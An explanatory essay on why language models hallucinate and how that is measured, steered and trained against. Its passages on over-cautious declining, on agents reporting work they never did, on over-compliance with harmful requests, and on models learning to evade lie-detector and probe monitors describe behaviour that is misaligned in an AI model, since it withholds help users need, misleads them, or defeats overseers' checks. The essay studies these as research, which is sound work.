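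In the number example, a simple strategy reaches half. Whenever the adversary reveals a new number that isn't a power of ten, the generator guesses the smallest number that hasn't come up yet. Otherwise it outputs a new power of ten, which is safe. In world 57, the adversary can reveal only 55 numbers that aren't powers of ten, so the generator makes at most 55 guesses and a finite number of errors. In the final world it keeps guessing forever and is always right, and all of its breadth comes from these guesses, which it couldn't check when it made them.

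This average can hide large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, show that for some lists, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave "sparse holes", arbitrarily long stretches of valid strings that it almost entirely omits. If similar statements are close together in the order, the generator produces almost nothing about whole subjects.

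In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) count a string only if the generator produces it before a deadline, and strings higher up the list have earlier deadlines. For some lists, the share covered by a generator that eventually stops making errors can then fall to zero. In the number example, the adversary can show only powers of ten for as long as it likes, so a generator that waits for evidence before guessing other numbers misses one deadline after another. A generator that keeps trying other numbers, but less and less often, can still cover half the list, provided the deadlines aren't too tight. Its error rate falls towards zero, but it never stops making errors.

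Tolerating more errors doesn't always increase coverage, though. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) construct a collection for which error-free generation is possible but covers a vanishing share of the language, and no amount of hallucination increases that share. The guarantee of one half doesn't apply because their collection is too large to write as a numbered list.

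These theorems concern what any learner could work out from a set of examples. They would apply equally to a network with separate machinery for inference and confabulation, so they can't establish whether the two share a process. They do show that a cautious model avoids some valid statements.

### Do abstention and negative examples help?

In the basic game, the generator must produce a new string at every step and cannot abstain. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also study a version with prompts, in which a small example shows the problem with this rule. Two candidate languages use only the letters *a* and *b*, and both contain every string that begins with *a*. Strings that begin with *b* must have an odd length in one language and an even length in the other. After a million examples that begin with *a*, a generator still has no basis for choosing how to continue the prompt "b".

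A model that has to name an unknown chemist's birthday is in the same position. If "I don't know" were allowed, the generator could answer that way until the adversary revealed a string beginning with *b*. Abstaining therefore removes the errors that come from being forced to answer, but it doesn't restore breadth, because the generator still doesn't produce the valid strings it is unsure about.

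Some claims that hallucination is inevitable have the same loophole. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove that any model must give infinitely many wrong answers about whether computer programs will eventually stop, a question that no algorithm can settle for every program. Their proof assumes the model must answer yes or no, so it doesn't cover a model that can abstain.

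Negative examples help more. If the adversary also reveals invalid strings and labels them invalid, then for every list the generator can eventually cover the whole language without errors. In the number example, learning that 57 is valid and 58 is invalid is enough to identify the world. Kalavasis and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for using human feedback in post-training.

Like Karbasi and colleagues' result on detectors, the proof needs correct labels, which raters' preferences don't supply. Negative examples are also least informative about arbitrary facts. Learning that 3 May is wrong for the chemist leaves 364 other possible dates and doesn't help with the next chemist.

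### Does less hallucination mean less creativity?

If invention and useful inference always rose and fell together, any method that reduced hallucinations would also make a model less inventive. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected roughly that. They tested three methods that change how a model produces its answers, without further training:

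- Chain of Verification (CoVe) has the model draft an answer, write questions that would check the draft, answer them and then revise.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) subtracts the predictions of an earlier layer of the network from those of a later one, which favours tokens that gain support as the text passes through the network.
- Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds documents from a search to the prompt.

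The study separated two kinds of creativity: convergent creativity, which means solving a problem correctly within given constraints, and divergent creativity, which means coming up with different or unusual ideas. One benchmark, NeoCoder, has 199 programming problems and bans more and more of the usual techniques. Its divergent score is the share of techniques in the model's program that don't appear in a set of about 30 human solutions. The other benchmark, CS4, has the model revise stories to meet up to 39 requirements and measures how varied the wording is. The table shows the change in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method.

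| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B, −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for Llama 1B and 8B, about +2% for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5%, with one rise to +3% for Mistral 7B | About −8% for Llama 1B, −3% to −2% for Llama 8B and Mistral 7B |
| RAG | −5% to +3%, with no clear direction | Not tested |

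CoVe usually raised divergent creativity, DoLa usually lowered it and RAG made little difference. Convergent creativity barely changed with any of them. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that CoVe's questions lead the model to consider more alternatives. For DoLa, they found that activity in the early layers best predicted unusual solutions, and DoLa subtracts an early layer. When they strengthened the five layers most closely linked to creativity and weakened the five least linked, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity did not fall.

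This is good evidence that reducing hallucination doesn't reduce creativity by a fixed amount, but the effects are mostly small. Neither benchmark measures hallucination, so we can't tell whether DoLa removed more false statements than CoVe in these runs, or whether CoVe removed any. The divergent score for programming also doesn't require the program to work, so an unusual technique in a broken program counts as creative. The RAG result may be due more to the search than to the method, because the documents were coding tutorials and the problems were puzzles told as stories.

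Training may have different effects from these methods. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who used different rewards to train models on long-form answers. Creative writing got worse under the strictest reward for accuracy, but not under one that also counted detail and relevance.

### One process, two, or one with labels?

Researchers who believe in a single process can point to the link between Brazil and Assembly. On this view, a network extends patterns, and people sort the results into inferences and hallucinations only after checking them. Mohsin and colleagues hold a strong version of this view, in which "mechanisms enabling creative generation necessarily increase hallucination risk". Their example is temperature, a setting that, when raised, makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. A low temperature gives accurate but repetitive text, and a high one gives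 more variety and more errors. But temperature adds randomness to every choice, regardless of how well supported the choice is, so its effect on both variety and errors doesn't show that every control must affect both.

The opposite view is that the processes can be separated. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained very small networks on 50 capital cities and on single-digit sums, leaving out the four sums that combine 5 and 7. The smallest network, with about 1,500 parameters, got all four right in all 40 attempts but learned only 8% of the capitals. Larger networks learned every capital but failed all 40 attempts at the missing sums. None of the networks trained on both tasks together could do the missing sums.

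So storing facts and extending a rule can happen separately, but this only weakly supports separating inference from confabulation, because the study compares recall with inference. A wrong answer to 5 + 7 could come from the same attempt to extend a pattern as a right one. Even the successful network hadn't learned arithmetic in general, since it got 0% of additions right when the numbers went up to 19.

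Evidence from larger models is mixed. Training Llama to abstain on factual questions also made it lose some correct reasoning, but Che and colleagues' model kept its knowledge even after it had almost stopped answering. Whether a model answers can therefore change while its ability to find the answer stays intact.

That finding fits a third view, in which a single process produces the claims and the model learns to label each one as knowledge, inference or a guess. This view allows for useful guesses without assuming two separate mechanisms, but it requires a usable estimate of how well each claim is supported. Wu and colleagues' model had only a rough estimate outside mathematics. Experiments on networks' internal activity would have to show whether they contain better signals of uncertainty. On present evidence, I don't expect labels to be reliable enough to replace abstention, but this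 view fits the results better than the other two.

### A hypothesis, a citation and a story

The three views lead to different advice. Suppose a model proposes that a blood-pressure drug might slow a kidney disease, because papers on both mention the same enzyme. If we judge the process only by its results, we have to wait for a trial, and a failed trial would make the proposal an error even if it was well worth testing. Separating the processes is no easier, because the link may be a real mechanism or a coincidence like Brazil and Assembly, and a model could have learned either in the same way. Labelling the proposal works well, because "This is a hypothesis, based on the shared enzyme" is true whatever the trial finds, and it shows a researcher what to check. Training that penalised every unsupported claim would remove the proposal.

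A citation is different because its purpose is to lead the reader to a source. Suppose a user asks where the chemist published a discovery in 1894. The model has learned which journal is likely and that it has published one volume a year since 1870, so it infers volume 25. It then adds "pages 112–118", which it has made up. If the page numbers happened to be right, judging by results would count them as a success, although the model had no basis for them. The idea of separate processes is more useful here because the citation combines a sound calculation with an invention, and a developer would want to keep only the calculation. Labelling the pages as a guess would make the answer honest but no more helpful. The best answer gives the journal and the probable volume, labels the volume as an inference, and leaves out the pages.

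In a story, the model can write that the chemist was born in Graz on 3 May 1868 without misleading anyone, because the user asked for fiction and the model isn't presenting the sentence as fact. The same sentence may also appear in a confabulated answer, and the network may have produced it in much the same way. Checking the story's details against the world would be pointless, and labelling every invented one would ruin a story the user already knows is fiction. A reward that penalises the sentence wherever it appears would teach the model to write worse fiction, so the reward has to depend on the user's request as well as the model's output.

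## Can training act on the guessing itself inside the network?

The same sentence can be fiction, an inference or a confabulation, and a reward based only on the sentence can't distinguish between them. Researchers have found signs in the network's activity that the model is guessing, which could make training more precise. Changing these signs can make a model decline a question it could answer, or invent an answer to one it would have declined. But many errors can't be detected from these signs, and training that uses them has so far only modestly changed what a model writes on its own.

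Each layer of a network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. A feature is a direction in the space of such lists, or a single unit, that tracks a recognisable property, such as "this is an athlete's name". Researchers test what a feature does by steering, which means adding or subtracting some of it while the model runs:

new activity = old activity + α × feature direction.

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. If the answer changes as a result, the feature influences the answer rather than only correlating with it.

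### How Claude declines to answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another. One example uses the name Michael Batkin, which the model doesn't recognise. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball. When asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and said it had no definitive record of such a person.

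The model declines by default because the chat format itself activates a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer", which promote the apology. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. Features related to sport promote naming a sport, but their influence is weaker in this case. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

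The researchers tested this by steering the model's features. When they strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes answered with words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the effects required steering far beyond the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that the circuit is only part of the explanation.

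The circuit also suggests how some hallucinations arise. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer about him too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such cases as misfires, in which the model recognises a name without knowing anything else about the person.

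If this is right, a model that never learned the birthdays of two chemists is more likely to invent one for the famous chemist than for the obscure one. The same mechanism could block a useful inference. If the chemist's name is unfamiliar, the "can't answer" features stay active even when the date of a doctorate would support a birth year of "about 1868". The circuit affects whether the model answers, but it doesn't separate good grounds for an answer from poor ones. The guess about Karpathy was reasonable for a deep-learning researcher.

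### Features for known and unknown names

These are case studies of a few prompts in one model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar with a more systematic search. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large stock. They searched these features for ones that were active for only one of the two groups.

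The best features worked for all four kinds of subject. One was active for Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model and then tested them in the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They used 100 questions about unknown subjects.

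| Change to Gemma 2 2B | Effect on how often it declined |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the "unknown" feature | Rose to almost 100% |
| Strengthen the "known" feature | Fell slightly |
| Remove the "unknown" direction from the parameters | Fell sharply |

Strengthening the "known" feature also made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was again strong, about twice the size of the layer's normal activity.

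The experiments also suggest how the features work. When a model recalls a fact about someone, certain attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) extract the person's attributes from the name. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced the heads' attention even to known names, so the feature can interfere with recall as well as prompt a refusal.

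A familiar name doesn't guarantee a right answer, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors. They left out questions the model had declined to answer and compared activity just before right and wrong answers. In Gemma 2B, the best feature distinguished a wrong answer from a right one in about 73% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The same feature was active in news reports with sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". It seems to track missing information in general, including when a writer is only reporting that something is unknown.

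### Does the model know that it is guessing?

A model may not be able to report a signal that researchers can read inside it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a subject, it leaned towards "yes" even for subjects it didn't know. Steering with the entity features changed that answer only a little.

Scott Alexander makes a much stronger claim in the 2026 essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, which compares a hallucinating model to a student who bluffs in an exam. According to the essay, researchers who observe a model while it hallucinates see features related to deception become active. Alexander doesn't name the researchers, but they are probably Hendrycks and colleagues, whose experiment Alexander described in an earlier essay, *The Road To Honest AI*. They compared a model's activity when it told the truth and when it lied, found a direction that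 seemed to represent truth, and used it as a makeshift lie detector.

Such a detector measures how closely the network's current activity resembles its activity during earlier examples of truth and lies. It can respond to a guess made without any intent to deceive, because guesses and lies share features such as weak support for the statement. The detector in the earlier essay also gave a slight signal of dishonesty during an answer that Alexander calls mostly honest.

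Recent work on lie detection distinguishes lies from false guesses. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false, and takes the model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. A model that never learned the chemist's birthday has no such belief about it, so a wrong guess is not a lie by this definition. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) makes the same distinction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) warns that earlier benchmarks often confused a lack of knowledge with deception, and cites evidence that simple detectors can misclassify negated sentences as lies.

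*The Geometry of Lies* tested cases in which a model denied knowing something it did know. A direction based on deceptive personas responded more to the wording of the reply than to whether the model knew the answer. The researchers then added a second direction, obtained by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody can answer. The combination ranked lies better than a standard detector in all four models, though in Qwen both were close to chance. So even for real lies, a deception signal is a poor substitute for a signal of what the model knows.

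Alexander's essay eventually drops the comparison with lying, because a guessing model has no better answer to hide. It concludes that the model gives its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong. The experiments on Claude and Gemma partly support this, since internal activity often differs when the model lacks an answer. A small project, *LLM hallucinations an internal tug of war*, also suggests that a signal of uncertainty can be present but be overridden by a competing process that produces a confident answer. But the signal can also be wrong, as in the Karpathy case, where the features for a known answer were active when the model had none.

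### Turning down the neurons linked to hallucination

If particular units cause hallucinations, a developer could try to weaken them directly. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for such units among a network's neurons, the individual elements of its layers. They asked each model trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They then fitted a simple classifier to predict hallucination from these shares, with most neurons' weights set to zero. The remaining neurons that predicted hallucination, between 1 and 35 in every 100,000, are the "H-neurons".

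The table shows how often the classifier was right on new answers. The figures in parentheses are the results for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The last column uses questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

| Model | Trivia | Biomedicine | Invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81% (61%) | 70% (53%) | 87% (57%) |
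| Gemma 3 4B | 77% (62%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% (65%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

The classifier learned only from trivia, so its results in biomedicine suggest that it picked up something general. Llama 3.1 8B is a serious exception, because its H-neurons did worse than randomly chosen neurons on invented subjects, which come closest to pure confabulation.

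Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor increased, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading text, give up a right answer when the user objected, and help with harmful requests. For example, a model with amplified H-neurons described cats' feathers when asked about them. The researchers conclude that these neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the answer is untrue or unsafe. This fits the evidence that training for approval can increase confabulation.

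It also means that weakening the neurons changes more than hallucination. One of the four tests counts a model as over-compliant if it follows a supplied text that contradicts what it has learned. But a user may want the model to follow the text, and weaker H-neurons might make it more likely to answer "Paris" when the user's document places the Olympics on Mars. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing the neurons isn't enough, because developers also have to keep the model helpful.

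In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two 4B Gemma models and slightly different methods. Detection worked again, but the selected neurons were not unique. In Gemma 3, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions correlated strongly with neurons that were not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave a noticeably different list, and no neuron appeared on the lists for all three sets of questions.

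Suppressing H-neurons had little benefit. When Cavus and colleagues switched off nine of them, Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they switched off random neurons from the same layers. They graded refusals as wrong, so some of the lost answers may have been refusals, but they didn't report refusals and hallucinations separately. They treat the drop as confirmation that H-neurons influence the model's answers. The experiment didn't show that suppression reduces wrong answers without losing right ones, which is the result that would be useful to a developer.

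### Steering while the model learns

Another approach is to stop fine-tuning from strengthening the habit. Lambert describes persona vectors, from a 2025 Anthropic project. Given a plain-language description of a trait, such as a tendency to make up facts, a program finds the direction in the network's activity that goes with it. Developers can monitor this direction, or subtract it while the model runs to suppress the trait.

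Developers can also add the hallucination vector during fine-tuning, so that it supplies a change that training would otherwise build into the parameters. Suppose the activity along the vector starts at 1, but a set of examples full of unfamiliar facts fits best when it is 3. Ordinary training would adjust the parameters until the activity reached 3. If the developers add 2 during training, the examples already fit, and the parameters don't need to change in that direction. When the developers remove the extra 2 afterwards, the activity returns to 1.

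This could help with the problem Schulman described, where training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to guess. But it only keeps the model's tendency to make things up at its starting level, so it can't remove a tendency learned in pretraining. A persona vector also represents that tendency in general, so subtracting it doesn't identify which of ten claims about a chemist the model made up.

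*Representation Tuning* (2024) trained an honesty direction into a model's parameters, instead of adding it each time the model runs, as steering does. On simple facts, the tuned model distinguished true from false claims slightly better than the original, which was already good at it. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers also improved the results. On common misconceptions, representation tuning helped, while steering had done little. Both kinds of tuning were also highly effective at training the model to state falsehoods.

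### Using internal features as a reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Goodfire used a network's features to produce the reward. They had Gemma 3 12B write long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled each claim as supported or hallucinated. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's activity, to predict those labels. One probe finds the claims, and another estimates how likely each is to be a hallucination.

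When the second probe flags a claim, the model is prompted separately to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction resolved the error. The reward is that estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini with web search as the judge.

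The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, which has three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less in ordinary writing | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the flagged errors themselves | 13 |

Only the first part remains if a developer uses the trained model without the probes. The other 48 points require running the probes while the model writes, generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim, and choosing the best. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 30%. The work is therefore better evidence for monitoring a model than for changing it through training.

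The 10% reduction is still worth having, because it had few side effects. The trained model made as many claims as the original, about 63 per answer, whereas the all-or-nothing reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* more than halved the length of biographies. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 51% of the time. The trained model's score fell only from 55.4% to 55.2% on the reasoning test BBH, but it lost two points on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

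Many errors remained even with the full system. The probes flagged about 56 of every 100 hallucinations the trained model wrote. Of these 56, the model corrected 12, properly retracted 20 and mishandled 24. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the rest of an answer break down. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so any mistakes it makes consistently would affect both, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

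The same study contains some of the clearest evidence that a network's activity holds information that doesn't appear in the model's output. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 corrections for each error, then selected one using the probes and one using Gemma's own ratings of the corrections from 1 to 10. The probes' selections were right nearly 15 percentage points more often.

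### Does training remove the habit or hold it back?

When a model stops inventing birthdays after training, the training may have removed the guessing inside the network, or it may only have stopped the guesses from appearing in the output.

The best-known example of training that suppresses a behaviour without removing its source involves toxic language. In 2024, Lee and colleagues found that preference training led GPT-2 to bypass the units responsible for toxic text but left those units in place. This shows that suppression without removal can happen, but toxicity is a different behaviour from hallucination and GPT-2 is much older and smaller than current models, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens with hallucination.

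The evidence on hallucination is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had fitted to instruction-tuned models to the corresponding base models, and the same H-neurons still predicted hallucinations. In most of the models, instruction tuning changed these neurons' parameters less than those of other neurons. Since many other neurons carry a similar signal, these results don't rule out important changes elsewhere in the network.

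The steering experiments are more informative. When Ferrando and colleagues removed a single direction from Gemma's parameters, many of its refusals disappeared. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the known-answer features, Claude again invented a sport for Michael Batkin. In both cases, the model could still produce invented answers, and post-training had mainly taught it when to decline. None of these studies compared a network before and after training with a ternary reward, a comparison that would test the question more directly.

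Removing the ability to guess may be the wrong goal anyway, because a model that could no longer produce a plausible sport for an unknown name would also be worse at fiction and at educated guesses. A developer needs a control that blocks unsupported claims and lets supported ones through, but current controls are unreliable. Liang and colleagues note that refusals learned through supervised fine-tuning are often formulaic, and that rephrasing a question can change whether the model refuses. A control that depends on whether a name is familiar also fails in a predictable way, as it did with Karpathy.

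### Where the signals fail

A signal can work well on one kind of question and poorly on another. In tests by Cavus and colleagues, a classifier trained on biomedical questions distinguished hallucinations from correct answers in 97% of biomedical pairs but only 63% of general trivia pairs. The classifier trained on trivia transferred better, succeeding on 87% of biomedical pairs. A developer who tested the first classifier only on biomedical questions would greatly overestimate how well it works on trivia.

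Some errors may leave no sign of guessing. A model that learned the chemist's birth year from a widely repeated misprint learned it the same way it learns true dates, so a probe for uncertainty would have nothing to detect. A probe trained on labels from a web search might catch some of these errors, for example by learning which subjects tend to have bad sources, but then it would not be measuring whether the model is guessing.

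Using a signal as a reward also makes it a worse monitor, even if the model never learns to evade it. Suppose a probe flags 56 of 100 hallucinations, as in the Goodfire study, and training then eliminates nine tenths of the flagged ones but none of the others. The model now hallucinates about half as often, but the probe catches only about one in nine of the remaining hallucinations, because most of them are ones it missed from the start.

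The model may also learn to evade the probe. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that training against a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion. Deception fell when the detector caught most lies, the KL penalty was high and the training method was off-policy, meaning it didn't rely on the model's own latest answers.

Prasad and colleagues reduced the risk by applying their reward probes to the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model being trained. Training therefore couldn't raise the reward by changing only the trained model's internal activity. They found that the probes worked equally well on the trained model, though they caution that more training might change this.

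Running the probes on a frozen copy makes it harder for training to target the guessing itself. Because the probes read the copy's activity, the reward depends only on the text that the new model writes, as with an ordinary reward model. The same correction would get the same score whether the new model reasoned it out or guessed it. Reading the new model's own activity could in principle separate the two cases, but training could then change that activity without making the answers any better supported.

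## How often do current models still make things up, and in which settings?

On hard factual questions, the leading models of late 2026 give wrong answers to about 2 to 20 of every 100, depending on the model. The differences depend as much on how readily a model declines to answer as on how much it knows. Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a search engine or a code editor, can also invent search results or report work they never did. OpenAI's newer models do this much less than their predecessors, but it's unclear whether training on factual questions contributed to the improvement.

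### The model that knows most still guesses

The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it means little without the model's accuracy. The table takes its figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and its November article on GPT-6.2. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

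| Model and effort setting | Right, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 65 to 79 | 12 to 21 | 9 to 14 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | about 5 | about 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% |

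Some of these figures follow from the test's net score, which is the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it must get about 12 questions in 100 wrong. Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50% and a net score of 48, so its accuracy must be about 65%. Artificial Analysis reports that only Fable 5.2 is more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's accuracy is between those of the other two.

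Gemini 4 Argon scored 4% at high effort. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon also scored 4%, but its rate at high effort was 11%. Reports have disagreed about which model scored 4%.

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly but still has one of the highest rates, partly because the rate divides wrong answers by missed questions, and Fable misses few. Twelve wrong answers make a rate of 57% for a model that misses 21 questions, but only 23% for one that misses 52, as Argon does. The questions Fable misses probably also include many on subjects it has learned a good deal about, where a wrong answer looks well supported. Claude made a similar mistake when it recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and then credited him with someone else's paper.

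Fable 5.2 gives about six times as many wrong answers as Argon to the same questions, but also 31 more right ones per 100. Whether that makes it the better choice depends on how much harm an error does, so someone checking a drug dose could reasonably choose a different model than someone looking for leads in an archive. The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, the same penalty as the ternary reward, and Fable 5.2 leads comfortably on it. If the penalty were three points and the models answered exactly as before, Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models would all score between 42 and 44. With a nine-point penalty, Argon would lead with about 29 and Fable 5.2 would fall to about −29.

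The effect of more reasoning varies. Between high and max effort, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67, so it gave more right answers without giving more wrong ones. Carbon's hallucination rate, however, nearly tripled between medium and high effort.

### What a low rate can hide

A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero on the leaderboard. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, although a network with only 1.7 billion parameters can't store many obscure facts. If it got 5 of every 100 questions right, a rate of 8% would mean that it answered 7 or 8 of the other 95 wrongly, more than it got right, and declined about 87.

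The Gemini models' low hallucination rates are more impressive because their accuracy is respectable, but the rates may partly reflect the models declining questions they could have answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the previous version of the test, reports that Argon answered 50% of questions correctly, five percentage points below Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Combined with the older model's hallucination rate of 50% in spring 2026, this implies the following trade-off per 100 questions.

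| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | about 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | about 8 |

Argon gave about 14 or 15 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. The missing five could be facts that Argon never learned, or facts it learned but didn't give. To find out, a tester would have to make Argon answer the questions it declined and count how many it got right. A result well above chance would show how much knowledge Argon leaves out when it declines. It wouldn't prove that Argon should have answered, since many of those answers would still be wrong. Declining also hurts users who have nowhere else to look. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a chat application where a model with little stored knowledge gives poorer results than one with a lot.

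OpenAI's models improved in a different way. In spring, GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and about 37% wrong. In September, GPT-6 Astra at max effort got 63% right with a rate of 51%, which means it got about 19% wrong. Declining more questions at random can't explain this change, because accuracy rose while wrong answers roughly halved. On the newer version of the test, the rate then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude's rate also rose, from 36% for Opus 4.7 in the spring to 50% for Opus 5.5, although the two results may come from different versions of the test.

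Hallucination rates can differ greatly between versions of the benchmark. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% between the September article and the October one, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed. Artificial Analysis explains that version 1.1 leaves out saturated questions, which have become too easy to distinguish between models. Removing questions that Argon answered correctly would lower its accuracy but not change its hallucination rate, because the calculation doesn't include correct answers. Something else probably changed too, in the questions, the grading or the model, so a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is more honest than the other.

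None of these rates describes ordinary use, because the questions are hard and many people ask easier ones or use a model that can search the web.

### Errors that users noticed

Developers also run their own tests, some of which start from real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI removed identifying details, had the new model respond, and measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made errors in substantially fewer responses than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error. The improvement was largest when the models had little time to reason.

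OpenAI notes that error rates in this test are much higher than in normal use, because it uses conversations where models tend to hallucinate. Selecting conversations this way can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose an old and a new model each make errors in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. If the test includes only conversations where the old model failed, that model might err again in 60% of them, while the new model errs in about 10%. The new model's error rate on the test would be a sixth of the old model's, even though the two are equally accurate overall. If some of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, this effect could explain part of its disadvantage. It wouldn't explain progress on AA-Omniscience, where the questions don't come from one developer's past failures.

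The other weakness is that users can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who asks for the chemist's birthday and gets "3 May 1868, in Graz" will probably never find out that it's false, so the test rarely includes such conversations, even though they are where a false answer misleads most.

OpenAI uses the same test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two cheaper models, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Repeating the test makes model generations easier to compare, but it also gives developers a fixed target to improve on.

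OpenAI describes the training only in general terms. It made changes at every stage, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, and trained the model on many worked examples of the Model Spec, its document on how models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* adds that the smaller models use similar methods and share Astra's advances in factuality. This is too little detail to determine whether OpenAI penalised wrong answers more than abstentions, rewarded accurate confidence or did something else. The results show that a leading developer can reduce factual errors a good deal between generations, but not which of the rewards in the research literature is responsible.

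*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100Q-Hard, one of several sets of factual questions Anthropic uses. Mythos Preview got 60.1% of the questions right, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, and was unsure on 12.9%. If the remaining 27% were all wrong, it gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Fable 5.2 showed a similar pattern on AA-Omniscience, with high accuracy and a strong tendency to answer even when it didn't know.

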